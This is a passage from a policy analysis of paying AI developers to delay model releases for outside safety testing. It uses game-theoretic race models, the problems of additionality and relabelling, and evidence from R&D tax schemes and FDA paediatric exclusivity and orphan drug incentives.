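In Qi's worked example, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), so a perfect model would have a quality of 1. The units of time are arbitrary. With a growth rate of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, the value of the whole market to firms that release at time *t* is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*))

The first factor shrinks as profits arrive later, and the second grows as the model improves. A lone firm releases when *V* is highest, at *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 0.91 and the market is worth 0.715.

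The example now adds a rival and assumes that the first firm to release takes 60%. If both firms plan to release at 2.40, each expects half of 0.715, or 0.358. A firm that releases a moment earlier gets 60%, or 0.429, so its rival will plan to release earlier still. The planned dates keep getting earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second.

A firm that goes second has no remaining competitor, so it waits until 2.40 and takes its 40%, worth 0.286. Going first is worth 0.6 × *V*(*t*), which equals 0.286 when *t* is about 0.72. Competition therefore cuts the first firm's development time by 70%, from 2.40 to about 0.72, and lowers the quality of its model from 0.91 to 0.51.

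Qi has both firms releasing at about that point, which would give them only 0.238 each. Either firm would earn more by letting the other release first and waiting until 2.40, so one early and one late release is more plausible. Both firms would then earn 0.286.

### Does a compulsory wait make models worse?

Qi's most surprising result is that a compulsory waiting period lowers quality. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its model is ready, freezes it, waits for a fixed time and then releases it. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait. With a wait of 0.3, they would announce at 0.42 and still release at 0.72, but the model's quality would be 0.34 instead of 0.51. If that were right, a funder who paid for a testing window could also lower quality.

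The algebra in Qi's own appendix does not support this. A fixed wait postpones income by the same amount for the firm that goes first and the firm that goes second, so each loses the same percentage, about 3% for a wait of 0.3. The two incomes are therefore still equal at the same date, and firms still announce at 0.72. The frozen model is as good as it would have been without the rule, but it reaches the public 0.3 later, at 1.02.

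Qi also expects a wait to improve quality if firms are allowed to keep developing their models during it. But then a firm could announce an unfinished model at 0.42, finish it during the wait and release it at 0.72, as it would have done without the wait. Only the freeze prevents this, so a funder who pays for a testing window should start it when the developer hands over the version it intends to release.

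A complete freeze would be too strict, because the developer needs to fix what the testers find. A workable agreement would allow these fixes and leave time to test the fixed version. METR barely had that time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In Qi's game, each firm also makes only one model, whereas a real developer can freeze one model while training its successor. Quality and safety are the same thing in the game, but more development can make a real model both more capable and more dangerous, so a month of development is a poor substitute for a month of testing.

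China may offer a real-world check. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, which Qi compares to the frozen wait. But Qi concedes that whether the requirement has lowered the quality of Chinese models is an open empirical question.

### The payment that holds both developers to a date

Qi doesn't consider paying firms to wait, but the same example yields a price. Suppose a funder wants both firms to hold their models until 2.40 and will pay only those that do. A firm that waits gets half the market. A firm that breaks the agreement just before the date gets 60% but loses the payment. To remove the temptation, the payment to each firm must be at least

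(0.6 − 0.5) × *V*(2.40) = 0.1 × 0.715 ≈ 0.072

The funder pays about 0.143 in total, a fifth of the market's value at that date. If the market were worth a hypothetical $50 billion, each firm would need $5 billion.

The formula works for any release date up to 2.40. For later dates the price is slightly higher, because a firm that breaks the agreement would do so at 2.40, when the market is worth the most. With Qi's baseline estimate of the harm from poor models, the best release date for society is 2.64, and holding both firms until then costs about 0.073 per firm.

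Each firm earns 0.286 by racing and 0.358 if both wait, so both are better off waiting together even without the payment. With the payment, each earns 0.429, which is 50% more than by racing. The payment is necessary only because neither firm can trust the other to wait. A rule that bound both firms would hold them to the date without any payment.

The price depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. The table shows the same calculation for other shares, with a joint release date of 2.40 in each case.

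| First mover's share | First release in a race | Quality at that release | Each firm's profit from racing | Each firm's profit from waiting together | Payment to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 | 0.358 | 0.036 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 | 0.358 | 0.072 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.358 | 0.143 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.358 | 0.286 |

In every row, the payment equals what each firm already gains by waiting instead of racing. A worse race would make that gain larger, so the funder must pay more to keep the firms from racing.

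### When one firm distrusts the other

A payment of 0.072 is enough only if each firm expects the other to wait. A firm that expects its rival to break the agreement would earn 0.358 by waiting (0.286 plus the payment), but could earn up to 0.429 by breaking the agreement first. To make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, the funder must pay each firm (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.715, or about 0.143, which is twice as much.

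The funder can avoid most of that extra cost by promising a firm 0.143 if it waits while its rival breaks the agreement, and 0.072 if both wait. If the firms believe the promise, neither gains by going first, and the funder never has to pay the 0.143.

In this game, paying only one of the two firms works as well as paying both. Suppose the funder pays the first firm 0.143 to wait until 2.40 regardless of what its rival does. The second firm no longer has to worry that the first will release before it, so it also waits until just before 2.40, when the market is worth the most. The funder spends 0.143, the same as when it pays both.

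Paying one firm works because Qi's firms hurry only because they fear losing first place. With a third developer, the two unpaid firms would still race each other, so the funder would have to pay all but one. The unpaid rival must also know about the payment and believe that the paid firm will keep to the agreement. No payment to one firm would persuade the other to wait beyond 2.40, because from then on it loses money by waiting.

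### How much is first place worth?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the first-mover's share in AI. The research institute RAND describes one view that early leads in AGI wear away because rivals invest and imitate, as they have with past technologies, and another that AGI may be different in ways that let a leader stay ahead permanently.

In Gan's game, three developers compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are tied. By the same formula, falling four weeks behind two tied rivals would reduce a developer's chance from 33.3% to 31.8%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that would be an expected loss of about $15 billion, several times the highest four-week cost in the earlier example based on Anthropic's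 accounts.

Gan did not measure the figure of 1.08 but chose it so that the developers in the game would race at an assumed speed. The figure also describes a delay to research, which longer testing of a finished model does not necessarily cause.

Evidence from actual releases is mixed. Qi notes that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within about two weeks in November 2025, and sees this as evidence that companies time their launches against each other. If so, a developer that waited four weeks could lose its place to three rivals. But Anthropic's sales kept growing fast while it held back Mythos. Each is a single episode with other possible explanations.

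### How far rivals would slow down

Rivals slow down less in Gan's game than they would in Qi's. Gan's game has three developers, and each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When they race, each spends 50% on this research, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%.

Gan then has one developer cut its research to almost nothing. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three had made the same cut, it would have fallen to 6%. If Gan's numbers are right, a funder who pays one developer to slow its research can expect about 27% of the reduction in risk that would come from slowing all three.

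For small changes, rivals may speed up. They slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that a developer keeps when it loses, where *N* is the number of developers. This condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. In a more optimistic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should also slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to move more cautiously.

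The effect of a payment depends largely on whether firms' own fear of a catastrophe gives them a reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which it doesn't, because a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally and so doesn't affect a firm's choice between being first and being second. In that race, a payment would have to outweigh the whole advantage of being first to persuade a firm to delay.

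*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading system is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pausing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. A temporary payment might be most useful at these levels, because firms that had begun to pause together could have reason to continue after the money stopped. Faster progress in safety also makes pausing easier to sustain, so paying for better testing methods might help even if no release date changed.

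The same paper warns that pausing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest system until release, because the firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. Paying for longer testing could worsen this problem by lengthening the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the developer keeps the model secret during that time, its rivals have more reason to suspect a hidden lead and keep racing.

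Slow news can also keep firms racing in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another game by the same pair. Each firm wants everyone to stop but would prefer to stop second. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. A funder could reduce both problems cheaply by publicly confirming, as soon as the wait begins, that the developer is holding back a model and roughly what that model can do.

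### Money for testing that pays for capability work

Paying a developer for tests it had already planned frees its own money for other work, just as a computing grant does. A payment for delay mostly replaces the profit the developer gives up by waiting, so it leaves the developer with about as much money as an ordinary release would have. Only the surplus above the developer's real costs, such as the overpayment of more than $2.2 billion in the earlier example, is new money.

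Whether a surplus speeds up capability work depends on what is holding the developer back. Anthropic already has enough cash and credit to pay for any research it thinks worthwhile, so extra cash would change little. A payment in chips could change more, because the company is short of computing power.

Suppose Anthropic spent the whole $2.2 billion surplus on computing power for capability research over 18 months, the length of the period of rapid progress that Gan models. At its current level of commitments, that would add about 2% to its total computing power. By Gan's formulas, Anthropic would then finish the period about a week sooner. The payment would fund four more weeks of testing on one model but bring later, more dangerous models forward by about a week.

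During a delay, the developer can also train the model's successor on chips that would have served customers, while the funder makes up for the lost sales. This effect is probably small. If a tenth of the computing power that serves customers in Gan's scenario went to research during a four-week delay, research would run about 4% faster, and the developer would gain roughly a day.

Successful testing can also encourage a developer to hurry. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no developer changed speed. But developers feel safer and race harder, raising the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the improvement.

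Restricting the money to safety work does not fully solve the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. A test that shows an AI agent ignores its instructions helps protect the public, but it also helps the developer build an agent that customers will pay more for. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, have less commercial value, so paying for them is less likely to improve the product.

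Paying a smaller developer is riskier, because lack of money may be the main thing holding it back and a large payment could bring it level with the leaders. In Gan's game, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. A payment that turned a struggling company into a serious competitor could therefore add more risk than the extra testing of its model removed.

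## Whether the payment buys testing that would not have happened

Suppose a developer already plans to test its next model for six weeks, and a funder pays it $100 million a week to test for eight. The funder spends $800 million but gets only two extra weeks of testing, at $400 million each. Economists use the word additionality for the share of a paid-for activity that would not have happened without the payment, which here is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

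The price of each added week of testing is the weekly rate divided by the additionality, which is the share of paid weeks that would not have happened without the payment. At 5% additionality, the funder would pay 20 times the weekly rate for each added week. If the developer was going to delay anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, additionality is zero and any payment is wasted.

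The two extra weeks may also displace other tests. Skilled testers are scarce, and a developer that needs them for longer on one model may take them off another. If the second model loses a week of testing, the funder has bought only one extra week of testing overall. A developer could also stretch the same tests over eight weeks, or drop some of its own because the funder's evaluators now run similar ones.

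### Why the baseline is hard to observe

The baseline is the amount of testing the developer would have done unpaid, which is six weeks in the example. Once a developer accepts a payment, nobody can observe what it would have done without one. Before the offer, only the company knows its testing plan, which can change when a bug turns up or a rival launches. Past behaviour is a rough guide at best, since the time outside testers had with OpenAI's models ranged from eight days to four weeks within a single year.

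If the funder pays only for weeks beyond the baseline, the developer gains by understating the baseline. A developer that intends to test for six weeks but writes four in its plan would collect $400 million for testing for eight, instead of $200 million.

A developer could also lower the baseline by actually testing less. If the funder uses the testing time for one model as the baseline for the next, each week the developer cuts now is worth $100 million later. The programme would then shorten testing on the first model before it lengthened testing on any other.

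In 2008, Britain gave some medium-sized companies a similar reason to delay projects. It made its tax relief for research and development (R&D) more generous for them, but only for spending from 1 August. The government named the date 16 days in advance, but a 2007 law had already set out parts of the change. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) studied the reform in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* and did not count 2008 as a year under the new rules, partly because companies could have delayed spending. Congress might debate a payment for AI testing for a year or more, which would give developers much longer to prepare, so a funder would need a baseline of their testing from before the debate began.

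### Four ways to set a baseline

A funder could estimate the baseline, meaning how long the developer would have tested without payment, from the developer's past testing, its rivals' testing, a plan it has published, or a lottery that decides who is paid. The table applies the first three methods to the developer that would have tested for six weeks and tests for eight when paid. The baselines in the table are invented.

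| Rule | Baseline | Weeks the funder pays for | Weeks added | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0 weeks | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Rivals' average | 3 weeks | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Tests on the last model | 4 weeks | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Published plan | 5 weeks | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Past testing is the easiest baseline to find, and the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation uses last year's spending. For a fast-growing company, though, last year's figure is too low. If a developer's testing budget doubles from $40 million to $80 million only because the whole company has doubled in size, a 25% credit on the increase pays it $10 million for testing it would have done anyway.

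The main attraction of paying only for testing beyond the rivals' average is that a developer can't lower that average by testing less itself. But the rule favours developers that were already careful. If the average were three weeks, a developer that had planned one would have to add two unpaid weeks before it earned anything, and it might not bother. There are also so few leading developers that they could all drift towards shorter tests together, and they don't publish comparable figures from which a funder could calculate an average.

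A published plan at least commits the developer publicly before the payment arrives. But once developers know that the plan sets their payment, they will publish cautious plans. Plans can also be too ambitious. OpenAI, for example, did not deliver the 20% of computing power it promised its safety team. A funder that had used that 20% as its baseline would have paid nothing for an increase from 2% to 15%, even if OpenAI would never have made the increase without payment.

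In a lottery, the funder takes applications, pays a random half of the applicants and compares the two groups. The losers show what the winners would probably have done without the payment, and no developer can change that comparison by misstating its plans. But with six applicants and three winners, there are only 20 possible draws, so even if every winner tested for longer than every loser, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. The losers are also the winners' rivals, so they may change their release dates in response. Drawing lots among models instead of developers would give a larger sample, but each developer could then move testers from its unpaid models to its paid ones.

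### What a British tax break bought

The 2008 reform provides strong evidence that a tax break can lead companies to do more research. It raised the asset limit for the most generous tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. Companies below the limit could deduct an extra 75% of their R&D spending from taxable profits, compared with 30% for companies above it. Loss-making companies below the limit could take cash instead. No other British scheme used the €86 million limit, and companies' 2007 accounts show no sign that they had adjusted their assets to fall below it. A company with €85 million in assets was therefore much like one with €87 million, and which of them got the more generous relief was almost random.

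Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared 5,744 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million. From 2009 to 2011, companies just under the asset threshold spent about £63,000 a year more on R&D than those just over it, compared with average spending of £74,000 before the reform. They also applied for about 0.05 more patents a year, compared with an average of 0.066 before the reform. Before the reform, there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in R&D spending or patent applications.

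The extra patents show that the extra research was real, because calling an ordinary expense R&D won't produce an invention. These patents were no worse than usual, judged by how often later patents cited them and how many countries the companies filed them in. AI testing has no obvious equivalent to a patent, because a good test may find nothing.

The researchers estimated that each 1% cut in the after-tax cost of R&D raised the amount of R&D by about 4%. Most other studies have found 1% to 2%. The table shows how the size of this response affects the result for a developer that spends $40 million a year on tests and then receives a 25% credit on all its testing. The 4% is the British estimate, and 1.4% is roughly the lowest response consistent with the British data. The other two responses in the table are hypothetical.

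| Rise in testing for each 1% cut in its cost | Testing with the credit | Testing added | Cost of the credit | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $126 million | $86 million | $32 million | 68% |
| 1.4% | $60 million | $20 million | $15 million | 33% |
| 1% | $53 million | $13 million | $13 million | 25% |
| 0.2% | $42 million | $2 million | $11 million | 6% |

Leading AI developers probably belong near the bottom of the table. In Britain, the reform had a significant effect only in industries where companies hold little cash relative to their capital. The journal version of the study, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), attributes the large effects to companies that were short of finance. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying those effects to companies of every size. They estimate that relief for large companies produced £1,258 million of R&D a year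 for £660 million of public money, but they assumed the 1.4% response and did not measure how large companies behaved.

Anthropic is short of chips, and a tax credit does not increase their supply. The British result applies better to small AI developers, though paying them risks adding another serious competitor to the race.

The British relief worked mainly by increasing R&D at companies that already did some, with little sign that it persuaded others to start. This finding is more encouraging, because the leading AI developers all test their models already.

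### How Chinese companies relabelled their spending

Chinese tax records show how much of a rise in reported R&D can be bookkeeping. Under a programme called InnoCom, companies that qualify as high-tech pay 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, they must, among other conditions, spend a minimum share of sales on R&D. Since 2008 the minimum has been 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for those with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million). Because the lower rate applies to all of a company's profits, a company with 1 billion yuan in sales and 100 million in profit would save 10 million yuan in tax by raising its R&D from 29 million to 30 million.

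Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. Many companies reported R&D just above the minimum that companies of their size needed to qualify for a tax cut. At the same point, their other administrative expenses dropped suddenly. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chinese accounts list R&D as a type of administrative expense, so a company can report a manager's salary or a travel bill as R&D instead. Reporting ordinary spending this way to collect a payment is called relabelling.

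The drop alone does not prove relabelling, since a company might really have cut its office budget to pay for research. Chen and colleagues built a model in which companies choose between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to the data on large companies. They estimated that companies had relabelled 24.2% of the R&D they reported, with the share ranging from 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. The programme also produced some real research, as the median company that took part raised its true R&D by 16.4%.

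Relabelling was heaviest among companies with few good research projects to fund. An AI developer may be in a similar position just before a launch, when it can afford more tests but can't find enough skilled people to run them.

More generous rewards also attracted more relabelling. In the model, with the minimum set at 6% of sales, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points.

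Chen and colleagues then compared InnoCom with an American-style credit of 20% on R&D above a company's past level. For the same real increase in R&D, the credit cost far less tax revenue if companies did not relabel, but more if they relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two schemes cost the same when companies relabelled about 14% of reported R&D. Relabelling makes a credit on the increase much more expensive because the real increase is often small, so relabelled spending can easily exceed it.

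If an AI developer relabelled ordinary work as testing at the Chinese average rate, that work would make up 24% of its claim. A developer that raised its true testing spending from $40 million last year to $42 million this year would then report about $55.3 million. A 25% credit on the reported increase would pay it $3.8 million for $2 million of added testing. Without relabelling, the credit would cost $500,000.

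There are two reasons to expect less relabelling from AI developers than from Chinese manufacturers. Chen and colleagues think relabelling is probably worse in developing economies. InnoCom also had an advantage over a credit partly because officials could concentrate their audits on fewer companies, and a tax agency could examine every claim from a handful of leading AI developers.

But large developers also have much more ordinary spending that they could relabel as testing. Relabelling 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 costs would nearly double a $40 million testing budget on paper. InnoCom companies also had to register in advance and pass a special audit. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary R&D credits, which lack those requirements, may be more open to relabelling even in developed countries.

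### Why relabelling would be easy in AI

A Chinese company that reported office travel as research was misdescribing it. An AI developer often wouldn't need to misdescribe its work, because much safety work also improves the product. For example, a developer can run difficult coding tasks to find out whether its model could act dangerously on its own, and use the same results to advertise the model to programmers.

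Many tests that researchers describe as safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

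| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28% to −43% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to general ability as the ability tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

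This matters most when a funder pays for results. If it offers a prize for a score on the misconceptions test, a developer can win by training a larger model for its customers, without any extra safety work. The prize would then pay for almost nothing that would not have happened anyway. Choosing a better measure can help a lot. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%.

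Funders can't rely on developers to choose the right test. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only as a comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues also noted that people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that the need for grants encourages researchers to describe ordinary work as safety work. A credit for a safety team's salaries would likewise encourage a developer to move people into the team.

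The 2024 models are now old, and later studies mostly test behaviour, which seems less closely tied to general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. It measures general ability with a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, so the boundary between ability and alignment is still unsettled.

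Another evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Tests like these suit a funder better because a developer would not win a safety prize by building a bigger model.

Wang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. If a funder let the developer choose the test, the developer could pick one that made its model look good.

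*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects with a low measured correlation with general ability. The rule would exclude the most obvious capability work, but the correlation is hard to measure reliably. Wang found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two of the benchmarks with seven models, but almost none (0.02) with 18. A fund assessing a single project would often have little data. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

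### Would a rich developer bother?

Arbel accepts that safety and capability work are hard to separate, but he thinks it would be "economically irrational" for developers to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies to capability research. He argues that they already have every reason to spend as much as they can on capability, and that exposure would damage their reputations.

The Chinese evidence suggests that relabelling doesn't need an elaborate scheme. Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling cost companies less than a tenth of what they saved by not doing the research. Slight overstatements of R&D cost little, and the cost rose steeply only for larger ones. At an AI developer, the decision might fall to an accountant who has to classify a project that really serves both purposes. Even a very rich company would find $10 million worth claiming.

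Arbel's argument is also mainly about whether developers would use the money to speed up capability research. If their spending on that research is already at its limit, a relabelled subsidy may not speed it up, but the public has still paid for testing that developers would have done anyway.

His argument about reputation is stronger, since journalists watch leading AI developers far more closely than they watch the average Chinese manufacturer. A false claim that became public could cost a developer more than $10 million. But this threat is weak when a claim is only debatable, as many claims would be.

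His case also depends on the subsidy being modest. A payment that made up for a four-week delay could be far larger, and Chinese companies relabelled more when the reward was larger. Paying for a later release date rather than safety spending would leave little to relabel, since anyone can see when a model comes out. But the funder would then depend entirely on knowing when the developer would otherwise have released it.

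## What happened when governments paid firms to test

For decades the American government has rewarded drug companies and hospitals for tests and technologies they would otherwise have neglected. This record can only suggest how AI developers might respond, because the industries differ. A drug can earn money for more than ten years, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug and what evidence it must provide, and no American agency has comparable authority over AI models.

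### Six months of extra protection for testing drugs on children

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only on adults. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to study their drugs in children, but few new studies followed. Three years later Congress offered a reward called paediatric exclusivity, which works in four steps:

1. The FDA sends a company a written request that sets out the studies it wants, how many children they should include and when they are due. A company can also propose studies and ask for a request.
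2. The company accepts or declines.
3. If it accepts, it carries out the studies and reports the results. The FDA normally has 90 days to check that the work matches the request.
4. If it does, the FDA keeps cheaper copies of the drug off the market for six more months, whatever the studies found.

Because bad results earn the same reward as good ones, a company has less reason to avoid a test that might embarrass it. Some of the most useful studies had bad results. Children who took the cancer drug irinotecan for one kind of tumour got worse faster and died sooner, and the FDA added a warning to the label.

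Most companies accepted the offer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined requests from 2002 to 2005 and found that companies had accepted 173 of the 214 for drugs still under patent (*Pediatric Drug Research*, 2007). By the end of 2005, the FDA had ruled on 55 sets of completed studies and granted the reward for 52. It then changed the labels of 45 of those drugs, often because children had been getting the wrong dose, taking a drug that didn't work or having side effects nobody had known about.

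Benjamin, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Pediatric Drug Trials*, counted 365 trials of 153 drugs in the programme's first decade. The FDA's list, *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted*, now covers 312 active ingredients. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) attributes 261 label changes between 1998 and 2024 to the reward alone, and another 132 to the reward combined with a law that requires companies to test certain new drugs on children.

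The jump from almost no studies to hundreds is good evidence that the reward worked, but the reward was not the only cause. In 1998 the FDA also issued a rule requiring studies of some new drugs, though a court struck the rule down in 2002. There is no comparison group to show how many studies companies would have done without the reward.

### Who profited from the reward

The cost of the studies hardly depends on how well a drug sells, but six more months without competitors are worth far more for a best-selling drug. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) estimated the profit on nine drugs that companies submitted from 2002 to 2004.

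For example, they looked at an acid reflux drug that sold about $3.8 billion a year, or $1.9 billion in six months. They assumed that half of this remained after production, marketing and distribution, and that 30% of that half went to tax, which leaves $667 million. The extra sales were more than three years away, so at a discount rate of 8% a year the $667 million was worth $515 million. The studies cost $7 million after tax, so the company gained $508 million.

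| What the studies covered | Yearly sales | Cost of studies after tax | Net gain, six months | Net gain, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $3,811 million | $6.9 million | $508 million | $251 million |
| Depression and anxiety | $2,147 million | $34.7 million | $242 million | $104 million |
| Type 2 diabetes | $1,453 million | $6.2 million | $134 million | $64 million |
| Attention deficit disorder | $602 million | $30.1 million | $70 million | $20 million |
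| High blood pressure | $302 million | $10.4 million | $41 million | $15 million |
| Bacterial infection | $28 million | $13.2 million | −$9 million | −$11 million |

Five of the nine drugs were best-sellers, compared with only 22% of all the drugs submitted in those years, so the typical gain was smaller. The median drug sold about $181 million a year. By the same method, a drug with those sales and three years of protection left would have earned about $23 million from the reward, while the studies would have cost about $10 million. A drug with sales below about $83 million a year would have lost money.

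Congress was considering cutting the reward from six months to three. Li and colleagues warned that a uniform cut could end studies of less profitable drugs, such as those for infections and high blood pressure, while best-sellers would still earn large returns. A three-month reward would still have overpaid the maker of the reflux drug by about $250 million (last column of the table).

Later studies also found large returns. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reported on an analysis of 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012, which found a median net return of $176 million, or 6.8 times what the companies had invested. The researchers suggested paying a fixed sum for each requested study when it is completed. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) found that four cancer drugs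 brought in an average of $309 million each in extra revenue, ranging from $42 million to $741 million, for studies that cost an average of $39 million. Patients and insurers pay these sums through higher prices, so the cost does not appear as a separate item in the federal budget.

Companies turned down the FDA's requests to study 41 drugs, and GAO found that none of those drugs were being studied. Congress had anticipated refusals and allowed the FDA to refer these drugs to a non-profit foundation that could pay for the studies. The FDA referred nine. Studying six of them would have cost at least $43 million, but the foundation was raising about $1 million a year and had not funded any of the studies. Companies also usually declined to study drugs whose patents had expired, because there was little or no protection left to extend.

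The reward also does little to make companies test sooner. It adds six months to the end of a drug's protection, so a company can wait until that protection is close to expiring. The four cancer drugs earned it between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved them. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress covering 2015 to 2020, gave an average gap of about six years between a drug's approval and the addition of information about children.

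Paediatric exclusivity, like a testing payment, buys information that a firm has little commercial reason to produce. Li and colleagues' median cost of $12.3 million per request is also close to the $10 million a week assumed earlier for testing an Anthropic model.

But a drug company runs these studies while it sells the drug to adults, so it loses no sales. In the Anthropic example, lost sales were almost the whole cost of a delay. The programme therefore shows that firms will run tests when the reward exceeds the cost of the tests, but not whether they would delay a product. A government also could not easily offer AI developers the same reward. Patents and FDA rules hold back generic drugs, but no such rule keeps out rival AI models, and six months of exclusivity would cover most of a model's commercial life.

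### The tax credit for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* lists its main incentives as research grants, a tax credit for clinical trials, a waiver of FDA filing fees and seven years of protection from competitors. The tax credit originally covered half the cost of the trials, but Congress cut it to a quarter starting in 2018. Arbel cites this credit as a model for AI safety.

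In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), Wesley Yin compared the number of new trials before and after the Orphan Drug Act. Trials for the more common rare diseases rose substantially and stayed higher, while the increase for the rarest was temporary. A tax credit lowers the cost of a trial but doesn't add customers, so it has the least effect where the market is smallest.

Companies also qualified for the incentives by dividing common diseases into small enough groups of patients, for example those whose tumours carry a particular mutation. In a 2009 paper on personalised medicine, Yin estimated that such subdivisions accounted for about half of the research the law had stimulated. This isn't necessarily abuse, since a drug aimed at one mutation may work better for the patients who have it. But Congress had meant to help people whose diseases nobody was studying, and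 much of the added research went to diseases that were already well studied.

Researchers disagree about which incentives mattered. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a literature review, describes a study of 160 drugs approved between 1985 and 2014. The seven-year protection outlasted the patent for only about a third of them, and supplied 17% of their total time without competition. That suggests the credit, high prices or cheaper trials mattered more. However, the study left out biologic drugs, which are made from living cells. In February 2026 Congress confirmed that the protection covers only the use for which the FDA approved the drug, according to Spencer Fane's *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029*.

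The orphan drug credit is the best precedent for the tax credits that Arbel and Americans for Responsible Innovation propose, and both of its weaknesses would probably reappear. A rare-disease drug can at least be sold, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons brings in no customers, so it is more like a drug for the rarest diseases. Developers could also split their products to qualify more often. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol, together. If a scheme paid for each model, a developer could claim twice for much the same work.

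### Vouchers for a faster review

Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases has also received a voucher for faster FDA review of a different drug. The voucher typically saves about four months, and the company can sell it. Congress extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases in 2012 (Ridley, *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, 2017) and later to treatments for public health emergencies. According to GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, mostly for rare childhood diseases.

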